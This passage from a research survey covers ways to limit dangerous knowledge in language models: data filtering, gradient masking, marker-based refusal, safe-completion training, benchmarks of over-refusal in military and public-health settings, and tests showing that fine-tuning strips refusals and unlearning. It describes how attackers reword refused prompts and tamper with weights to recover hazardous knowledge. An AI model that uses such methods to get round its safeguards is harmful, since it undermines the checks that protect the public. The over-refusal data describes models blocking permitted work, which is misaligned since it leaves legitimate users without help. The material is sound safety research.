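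Token filtering also held up better against adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered baseline. For the largest models, this required 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as much as RMU, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering over circuit breaking. The two comparisons used different models, subjects and post-training methods, so they don't give a single figure for how much better filtering is.

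The results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the tokens, the filter became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove far more text and training a larger model on what remains. This costs more and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### Whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse

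Ideally, a filtered model would refuse when a user asks about the missing subject, but it may be unable to learn to refuse questions about something it has never seen. Earlier researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model did not learn the distinction well and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

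The researchers think models learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy when nearly all the medical tokens are missing from the training data. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it consists mostly of common words. If so, a model has little basis for distinguishing between two unfamiliar subjects, and in a further test the filtered models did have difficulty telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all questions about a missing subject, but not to answer some and refuse others.

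### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Any practical classifier will miss some dangerous text. Gradient routing can reduce the harm from these misses by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns.

For each training example, the training algorithm calculates gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would affect the model's error, and uses them to adjust the weights. The method introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks some of these gradients, depending on the example, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer can later delete that part.

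*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves some weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. When the classifier labels an example dangerous with high confidence, training changes only the reserved weights. When it labels an example harmless with high confidence, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Examples with an uncertain label can change any weight. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

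The benefit comes from the uncertain examples. The researchers found that training on unlabeled dangerous text still changed mainly the reserved weights. Once these weights contain some of the knowledge, training on similar text tends to keep changing them, even without a label to direct the changes there.

They first tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They varied how much of the Spanish lacked a label. As that share grew, ordinary filtering soon failed because it left the unlabelled Spanish in the data, while Selective Gradient Masking lost its effect more slowly. However, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking was worse at English than the one trained on filtered data.

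In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general ability, their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training it took 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

Selective Gradient Masking was as hard to undo as strict filtering. In both cases, it took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the baseline, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. But the strict filter had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and Selective Gradient Masking kept more of that related knowledge.

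This method could help a developer whose classifier makes many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, at a setting that catches 98% of hazardous documents, is right about only 44% of the documents it flags. The developer could treat the doubtful documents as uncertain instead of discarding them. The developer could also keep a complete copy of the model for vetted users, since the reserved weights are deleted only at the end. It is unclear whether the method works for large models. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew, but they measured this only between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

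### Marking dangerous text instead of removing it

Token Inoculation takes the opposite approach from filtering. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), of the AI laboratory at the South Korean internet company NAVER, argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it is supposed to withhold.

The researchers start with a finished model and continue its pretraining on sensitive biology papers, placing a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They use a keyword-based score to choose which sentences to mark, about 40% of the total. Next they fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, training it to give the dangerous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives the marker to the public, so the model normally refuses.

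With Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals don't count as correct answers. The model's average on harmless subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training on similar data reduced the WMDP-Bio score further, to 1.9%, but the average on harmless subjects dropped to 47.9% because the model refused many of those questions too.

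The results were weaker on some other models. With Llama 3.1-8B, the average score on harmless subjects fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio was still 30.2%. Even Qwen2.5-14B refused 30% of ordinary virology questions when it had to write out its answers, compared with 48% after ordinary refusal training.

To test whether knowledge helps, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The correlation across 24 training runs was moderate (0.54).

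This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that removing knowledge made refusal easier, but the tasks were different. Their models had to refuse every question about medicine, so they only needed to recognise that the subject was unfamiliar. In the NAVER experiment, the models had to separate hazardous virology from harmless virology, which requires some understanding of both. Filtering therefore suits subjects a developer is willing to give up entirely, while marking is more useful where peaceful and dangerous questions are hard to separate.

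Marking also leaves all the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and in this respect Token Inoculation is closer to refusal training than to data filtering. A user of a hosted model gains nothing by typing the marker into a question, because the model learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer, where the user can't write. Someone running their own copy could put the marker there or fine-tune the model. Lee and colleagues don't consider attackers who hold the weights, and say an open-weight release would need other defences as well.

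### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered baseline when the prompt included the relevant one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers had also fine-tuned the model.

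It is hard to say how much this matters for misuse. The researchers point out that people who can find the right document for the model can also read it themselves. But a novice may not understand a technical paper, and the model could explain it. An exam that includes the answer in the supplied text can't measure how much that explanation would help.

Knowledge left out of the training data can be supplied to a model later, which is a weakness of filtering but can be useful when a company hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted researcher is using it. Rathi and Radford suggest giving vetted users a separate model trained on the missing material. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the material later without restarting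 training. In either case, the public would use a model that lacks the knowledge, and the company would have to decide whom to trust.

Filtering is also less reliable for changing how a model behaves than for removing facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe content from pretraining data to build safety in from the start. O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of the model and found that filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Removing descriptions of violence might therefore do little to make a model refuse to help with it.

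The evidence so far comes from small models and substitute tests:

| Experiment | Largest model | Knowledge targeted | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology relevant to weapons | Multiple-choice questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Described only as medium-sized | CBRN weapons | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Text prediction, exams and written answers |
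| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | Text prediction |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Sensitive biology, marked rather than removed | Multiple-choice questions and written answers |

The models from O'Brien and colleagues were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the baseline answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Larger models may behave differently. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt. No public experiment has tested this on a model near the frontier.

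A developer also has to decide before pretraining which subjects to leave out. If experts later identify a new danger, the developer can filter the data for the next model, but the current one has already learned the material. Refusal training and access rules are much easier to change.

Filtering does little to restrict planning, which a model learns from project schedules, delivery routes and computer programs as well as from field manuals.

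## Training a model to refuse, and measuring wrong refusals

A developer that can't remove an ability such as planning from a model can still train the model to refuse when someone appears to want to use that ability for violence. The trained model may mistakenly help with a harmful request or refuse a legitimate one, which researchers call over-refusal.

### Examples, ratings and written rules

Developers usually begin by giving the model example answers to imitate. From these it might learn to refuse a request for a bomb recipe but answer a question about the history of dynamite. No set of examples covers everything users might ask, so the model has to generalize to new requests. In doing so, it may rely on superficial features such as alarming words.

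Ratings can correct some of this. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model.

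A language model can also do some of the rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of written principles, which saves human work. OpenAI has broken its policy into separate clauses and scored answers against them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how a model trained this way refuses too often if the reward puts too much weight on avoiding harm, and gives away dangerous detail if the reward favours helpfulness too heavily.

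OpenAI also trains some models on the policy itself, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It used this method for o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. For each training request, OpenAI gives a model the relevant part of the policy and tells it to consult the policy before replying. A second model, which is also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the final model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the request, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.

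### What the model can't check

Training a model on a policy doesn't give it information about who is asking. Yuan and colleagues sent o3 two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked more directly how to do it.

A model receives only text and any files or images sent with it. It can use earlier messages and standing instructions from the company that built the product, such as a statement that all users are nurses. But it can't check any of this. If someone writes "I am an army medic", the model can't tell from those words whether the claim is true.

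Even if a user really is a biologist, that may not be enough reason for a model to answer all of their questions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company's report described five cases (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic's claim concerned what the research could support, which doesn't show that the scientists intended to build a weapon.

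### Rewarding a safe partial answer

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a newer approach called safe completion, which focuses less on the user's apparent intent and more on what the answer contains. In the training examples, the model answers harmless questions in full and gives general guidance without operational detail on restricted subjects. If even partial help would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests alternatives.

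During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores to get the reward (r):

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question, and the possible answers get these invented scores. A complete and clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so it earns a reward of 0. A flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, earning 0.1. A safe overview with useful alternatives scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, earning 0.6, so training favours the overview. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so a bare refusal could earn the full reward.

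The formula has a weakness, because it can also reward a mildly unsafe answer. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns 0.45, more than the flat refusal. The method therefore depends on the safety score falling steeply enough as answers become more dangerous.

OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model should consider whether its answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting a failed attempt. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

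### How well partial answers work

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training and comparing two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, and graded the answers.

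GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training. In that pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use requests and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, the category closest to violence, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

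Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of the increase comes from how OpenAI defined the scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point without doing any more of what the user asked.

Human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They still judged about one in ten of the safe-completion model's answers to be unsafe or borderline unsafe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

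Yuan and colleagues also used 620 requests related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point without reducing safety. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The harmless requests were meant to reveal over-refusal, but the results are reported as average helpfulness scores, which don't measure how often the model wrongly refuses a biologist's request.

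These are a developer's tests of its own method, and outside researchers have found partial answers to be much rarer in another setting. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe partial answers, an average of only 7.9%. The smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, reached 12.9% but was also the least consistent when the researchers altered the inputs. Larger models still mostly either refused or complied.

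### How models respond to soldiers' questions

To defend against terrorists, a soldier may need to understand how they operate. EdgeRunner AI, which develops language models for military use, built a test of whether models answer such questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*.

US Army veterans wrote the main set of 221 questions without using AI. The lead writer had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. The veterans chose questions that soldiers would really ask, that come up often, and that models would probably refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and three of the company's own on these questions.

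The researchers sorted the replies in two steps. A program first searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, a judging model classified the reply as a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject), or a statement that the model lacked the information. They counted blank replies separately, since these probably came from filters outside the model. They had tried using the judging model to assess every reply, but violent content often triggered its safety training, so it marked full answers as refusals.

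The models differed enormously:

| Model | Answered | Approximate number of 221 | Refused | Deflected | Lacked information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 147 | 25.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 120 | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 103 | 33.5% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 87 | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
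| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 19 | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 9 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 3 | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions of any public model, and GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest. Differences within one company could also be large. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on. Reasoning may lead the model to refuse more often by giving it time to consider its policy, though FitzGerald and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

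The low scores of the GPT-5 models look odd next to OpenAI's results. If these models give partial answers instead of refusing, many of their replies should count as deflections, but hardly any did. OpenAI's policy may have ruled out even partial answers to the military questions, or the judging model may have counted a reply as a refusal when it began with an apology and then offered alternatives. In any case, OpenAI rewards a model for giving safe general guidance on a restricted subject, while EdgeRunner counts a reply that gives only general guidance as a failure to answer.

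### What the military test can't show

The questions were deliberately provocative, so the results don't show how often a model would refuse a soldier's everyday requests. A model that refuses 95% of these questions might still translate documents and draft reports.

The results also don't show how good the answers were, because any reply without one of the listed phrases counted as an answer, even if it was wrong or evasive. By this count, DeepSeek R1 answered about two-thirds of the questions, but the test doesn't show how many it got right.

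Outsiders can't inspect the main set because EdgeRunner keeps it private. The company released one of two larger sets it generated with language models. The unreleased one has 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and scores on it closely tracked those on the main set for most types of reply. The released set of 1,047 questions is less realistic and includes some that nobody could answer, such as a question about the defences of a particular aircraft carrier that doesn't say which carrier. A refusal can hide the fact that a model lacks the information to answer. Llama 4 Scout replied that it lacked the information for 12.1% of the released set, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never gave that reply and refused 98.9% of the questions on safety grounds.

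FitzGerald and colleagues checked the judging model against two others, and each pair agreed on at least 98.6% of the replies they both judged. This makes the sorting look consistent, but all three could share the same mistakes, and the researchers left a direct comparison with human labels for later. The question set is also small. If its 221 questions were a random sample of such questions, a score near 40% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The gap between DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4.5 Opus is far larger than that, but the gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 38.0%, is too small to rank them.

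EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result, because refusals by general-purpose models are a reason to buy military ones. But it also reported that one of its own models, based on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, answered only 3.0% of the questions. The company then removed most of that model's refusals, which reduced its performance on other military tasks by about 2% on average. Removing nearly all of them reduced performance far more.

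The test does not measure whether a model answers questions it should refuse. It counts every answer as a success, so a model that helped anyone with anything would get a perfect score. FitzGerald and colleagues treat every question as legitimate because they assume a soldier is asking. A public chatbot could receive the same question from an insurgent, so its developer may have been right to train it to refuse.

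### A public health agency meets refusals

Wrong refusals also affect civilian agencies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the general commercial version, not Claude Gov, which Anthropic tailors for government. The court's order doesn't describe the prompts, so it is unclear whether they were harmless questions that sounded dangerous or requests for sensitive knowledge that the agency had good reason to want.

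As a remedy, Anthropic made an arrangement for the agency that took account of its "mission and expertise", which the model couldn't have established from the prompts. The court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome or thought Anthropic had been malicious or negligent, although the government later cited the episode in court as one reason for distrusting the company.

### The cost of each mistake

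A simple calculation shows why a developer might refuse a question even when nearly everyone who asks it is innocent. Let p be the share of attackers among the people who send a particular request, H the harm from answering an attacker, and B the loss from refusing a legitimate user. If the only choices are to answer or refuse, refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If H is 10,000 times as large as B, the developer should refuse when more than about one in 10,000 people asking is an attacker. H could be even larger for a question about making a pathogen spread more easily, because the worst outcome is a mass killing. For a question about infantry tactics that any library could answer, the model gives an attacker little extra help, so H is small and a refusal mostly hurts legitimate users.

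Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and p changes with the setting. On a public website, p is calculated over everyone who might type the question. On a hospital's or an army's own system it is probably much lower, so a refusal that is right on the website could be wrong there. A safe partial answer helps when p is uncertain, because it reduces both the harm from an attacker and the loss to everyone else. But it only works if the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part.

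A soldier asking about an enemy's bomb-making methods may need the detail that a partial answer leaves out. He may be in danger and short of time, and his commander has already authorised the work. If the model refuses, he may learn to reword his questions until it complies, or switch to a model that refuses less, even if it is worse in other ways.

A doctor treating a poisoned patient can often use an answer that covers symptoms and antidotes but not how to make the poison. If the model refuses altogether, she can usually ask a colleague or a poison centre, but this takes time. She also can't see how many attackers the refusal has stopped, so it looks like pointless caution to her.

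An attacker can learn from refusals. He doesn't need the model to answer every version of a question, only one, and a refusal tells him to try another. Suppose each wording has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a hosting company may notice the pattern and close the account. Still, a persistent attacker can often work around a correct refusal, while a legitimate user who is wrongly refused and gives up after one try gets no help. Making the model stricter may therefore do more to discourage honest users than to stop determined attackers. It works better against impulsive or impatient people, but developers have published little about how many would-be attackers are like that.

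### Separate models for vetted users

One way to ease the trade-off is to check users outside the conversation and give approved users a model that refuses less, so the public model can stay strict. Claude Gov already works roughly like this. The Department of War has used it since March 2025, and its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but can't block an answer.

FitzGerald and colleagues go further, arguing that armed forces need models whose developers never add the refusal training that gets in the way of military work, because removing refusals afterwards makes a model worse at other tasks. They would leave out only the behaviour that prevents soldiers from carrying out a mission, so a military model could still refuse to harass someone or reveal personal information.

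The main objection is that such models spread. A soldier could misuse or copy one, a contractor could lose control of it, or a foreign intelligence service could steal it. Whoever ended up with the weights would have a capable model with military knowledge and few refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues accept part of this, writing that military models need state-of-the-art security even if their training data was unclassified and public. The group of approved users can also grow legally. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, announced an agreement to provide Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

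How much a leak would matter depends on what people can already get. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, attempted about two-thirds of the veterans' questions, so a leaked model that answered the rest might help an insurgent only modestly with ordinary tactics. That may not hold for biological and chemical weapons, where a single good answer could matter far more. Armies have no lawful need to produce these weapons, though they need to detect them and treat the victims. A separate military model therefore makes most sense if it answers freely about conventional warfare but still refuses to explain how to make a weapon of mass destruction.

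## Testing whether a restriction survives fine-tuning

A model that refuses dangerous requests at release may answer them after a little more training. To check for this, a tester fine-tunes a copy of the model and repeats the safety tests. Few developers report doing this before releasing weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include such tests. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

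### Why refusals are easy to undo

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and it may also change only a small part of a model's behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this "shallow safety alignment". They compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that they differed mainly in the first few words of a reply. A reply that begins with an apology naturally continues as a refusal, but if it begins in some other way, the training does much less to stop the model from answering.

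Refusal also seems to depend on a limited part of the network. For *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers copied groups of weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. One type of component carried over far more of the refusals than the other. Further training that happens to disturb those weights can therefore weaken refusals across many subjects. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that post-training changes how a model represents refusal but not how it represents knowledge.

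The evidence comes from selected models, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that it does not show that post-training affects only style.

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could make safety-trained models, even hosted ones such as GPT-3.5, comply with requests they had refused. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken refusals.

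A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters could accidentally weaken the model's refusals of violent requests. Training on the letters doesn't reward refusing, so it does nothing to preserve that behaviour, and the hospital may not notice the change unless it repeats the safety tests.

### Attempts at a more durable restriction

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. In a common version, the developer trains the model to do badly on text about a dangerous subject while doing well on ordinary text. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on a dangerous subject no longer resembles the original pattern, and any answer becomes incoherent.

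Some developers also train against simulated tampering. They repeatedly run a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, then adjust the original so that the attack would achieve less. The best-known such method is TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

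Che and colleagues compared eight such methods by using each to remove knowledge of sensitive biology from the same model, Llama 3 8B. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, on which random guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives results for four of the methods. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer answers before any attack.

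| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering recovered most of the knowledge in every case except TAR, even though testing these models only with prompts would have suggested that it was largely gone. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR resisted tampering far better, but the model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

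The researchers also gave each method an unlearning score, which rewards it for removing dangerous knowledge and penalises it for damaging everything else:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general usefulness) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − random guessing)

Circuit breaking reduced the WMDP-Bio result by 0.44 and general usefulness by only 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.96, the highest of the eight. TAR removed almost as much knowledge but reduced usefulness by 0.38, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.09, the lowest. The score measures the models before any attack. A developer who relied on it alone would pick circuit breaking, which lost nearly all its effect under tampering.

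Later tests also weakened the original claims for TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how another group repeated the attacks on TAR and on an unlearning method called RepNoise. Changing ordinary details, such as the random seed or the training software, was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and sorted them by aim. Twelve try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All fifteen assume the attacker is limited in some way, for example to small changes to the weights or a short training run, but nothing enforces those limits after the model is released.

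The researchers applied six of the defences to each of four open-weight models, then attacked every defended model at three training speeds to see what happens when an attacker keeps going. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

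One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr was much less capable than the ordinary version, answering 43% of test questions correctly instead of 66%. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, so the attacker may end up with a model that is of little use. All 72 runs used the same attack dataset, and the researchers ran each combination only once, so the runs aren't independent experiments. We also can't tell from them whether VAA would have survived a longer attack.

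Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, similarly found that none of ten earlier defences withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the speed of training. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted about twice as long as any other in the fastest attack, but it also failed. The researchers then built a defence that makes further training unstable, and at a strong enough setting it resisted all the standard attacks. However, they also proved that an attacker who understands a defence of this kind can restore normal training by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

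Data filtering has done better than these methods in most comparisons, but its advantage is now disputed too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found in a small test that the *Deep Ignorance* model lost this advantage after a change that took little compute and left its answers the same.

### TamperBench

Researchers used to test each defence in their own way, which made the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models. Most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and five are versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had released with defences built in.

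The test includes nine kinds of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, six are malicious fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the one that did the most damage.

The researchers measured damage by giving the model harmful requests and having an automated grader score each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers also tested the model on part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and counted only configurations that lowered its score by no more than 10% of the original. Without that condition, the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% on the exam, down from 59% originally.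 Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be too incompetent to help much with them.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Differences between model families were small. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally resisted tampering better than their base versions; the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the base models did better, apparently because the post-trained models wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

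TAR was the most resistant of the five defended models. Its worst result was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its exam score before any tampering was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The model defended with CRL, a relative of circuit breaking, kept its exam score. CRL also reduced accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence, but it made almost no difference against malicious fine-tuning.

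Hossain and colleagues also built 21 defended models of their own by applying seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on the two post-trained models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Larger models were no more resistant to attack in a preliminary test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack.

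TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses, so these results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. The grader also can't establish that an answer would work in practice. A score of 0.9 shows that the model gave a detailed and convincing reply, which is weaker evidence of danger than a trial measuring how much the model helps people carry out a harmful task.

### How to build a sound test

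Defences have often proved less tamper-resistant in outside tests than their developers claimed. Casper and colleagues observe that developers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. A sound test therefore begins by stating how much training the attacker can do, what data they can obtain, and how many attempts they can make. The number of attempts matters because someone who can try 40 configurations will usually do better than someone who tries one.

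Testers can check whether their budget was large enough by plotting harmfulness as the attack continues. Zloczower and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on attacks against image classifiers and other models, which recommended doubling an attack's length and confirming that it became no more successful. If harmfulness is still rising when the test stops, the result shows only how harmful the model had become by then. Running the same attack on an undefended model provides a reference, since a harmfulness of 0.5 means little unless the tester knows what the model would have reached without the defence.

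A defence can also fit one attack too closely. In TamperBench, one kind of malicious fine-tuning was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so testing with only that kind would have underestimated the danger for the other seven. Harmless fine-tuning needs a separate test, because far more people will do it and they won't be looking for a loss of refusals. CRL could prevent some of these accidental losses, but it would look worthless if tested only against malicious attacks.

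The tester must also check that the model is still competent, both after the defence is applied and after the attack. The first check shows whether the defence made the model less capable, as TAR did, and the second shows whether the attacker ended up with a useful model.

Tampering tests are also useful for hosted models. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompts did, and that the success rates of the two methods tended to rise together. A developer can't try every prompt users will think of, but a fine-tuning test gives a cautious estimate of what those prompts might bring out.

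Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively evaluate what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards.

### Working out a budget

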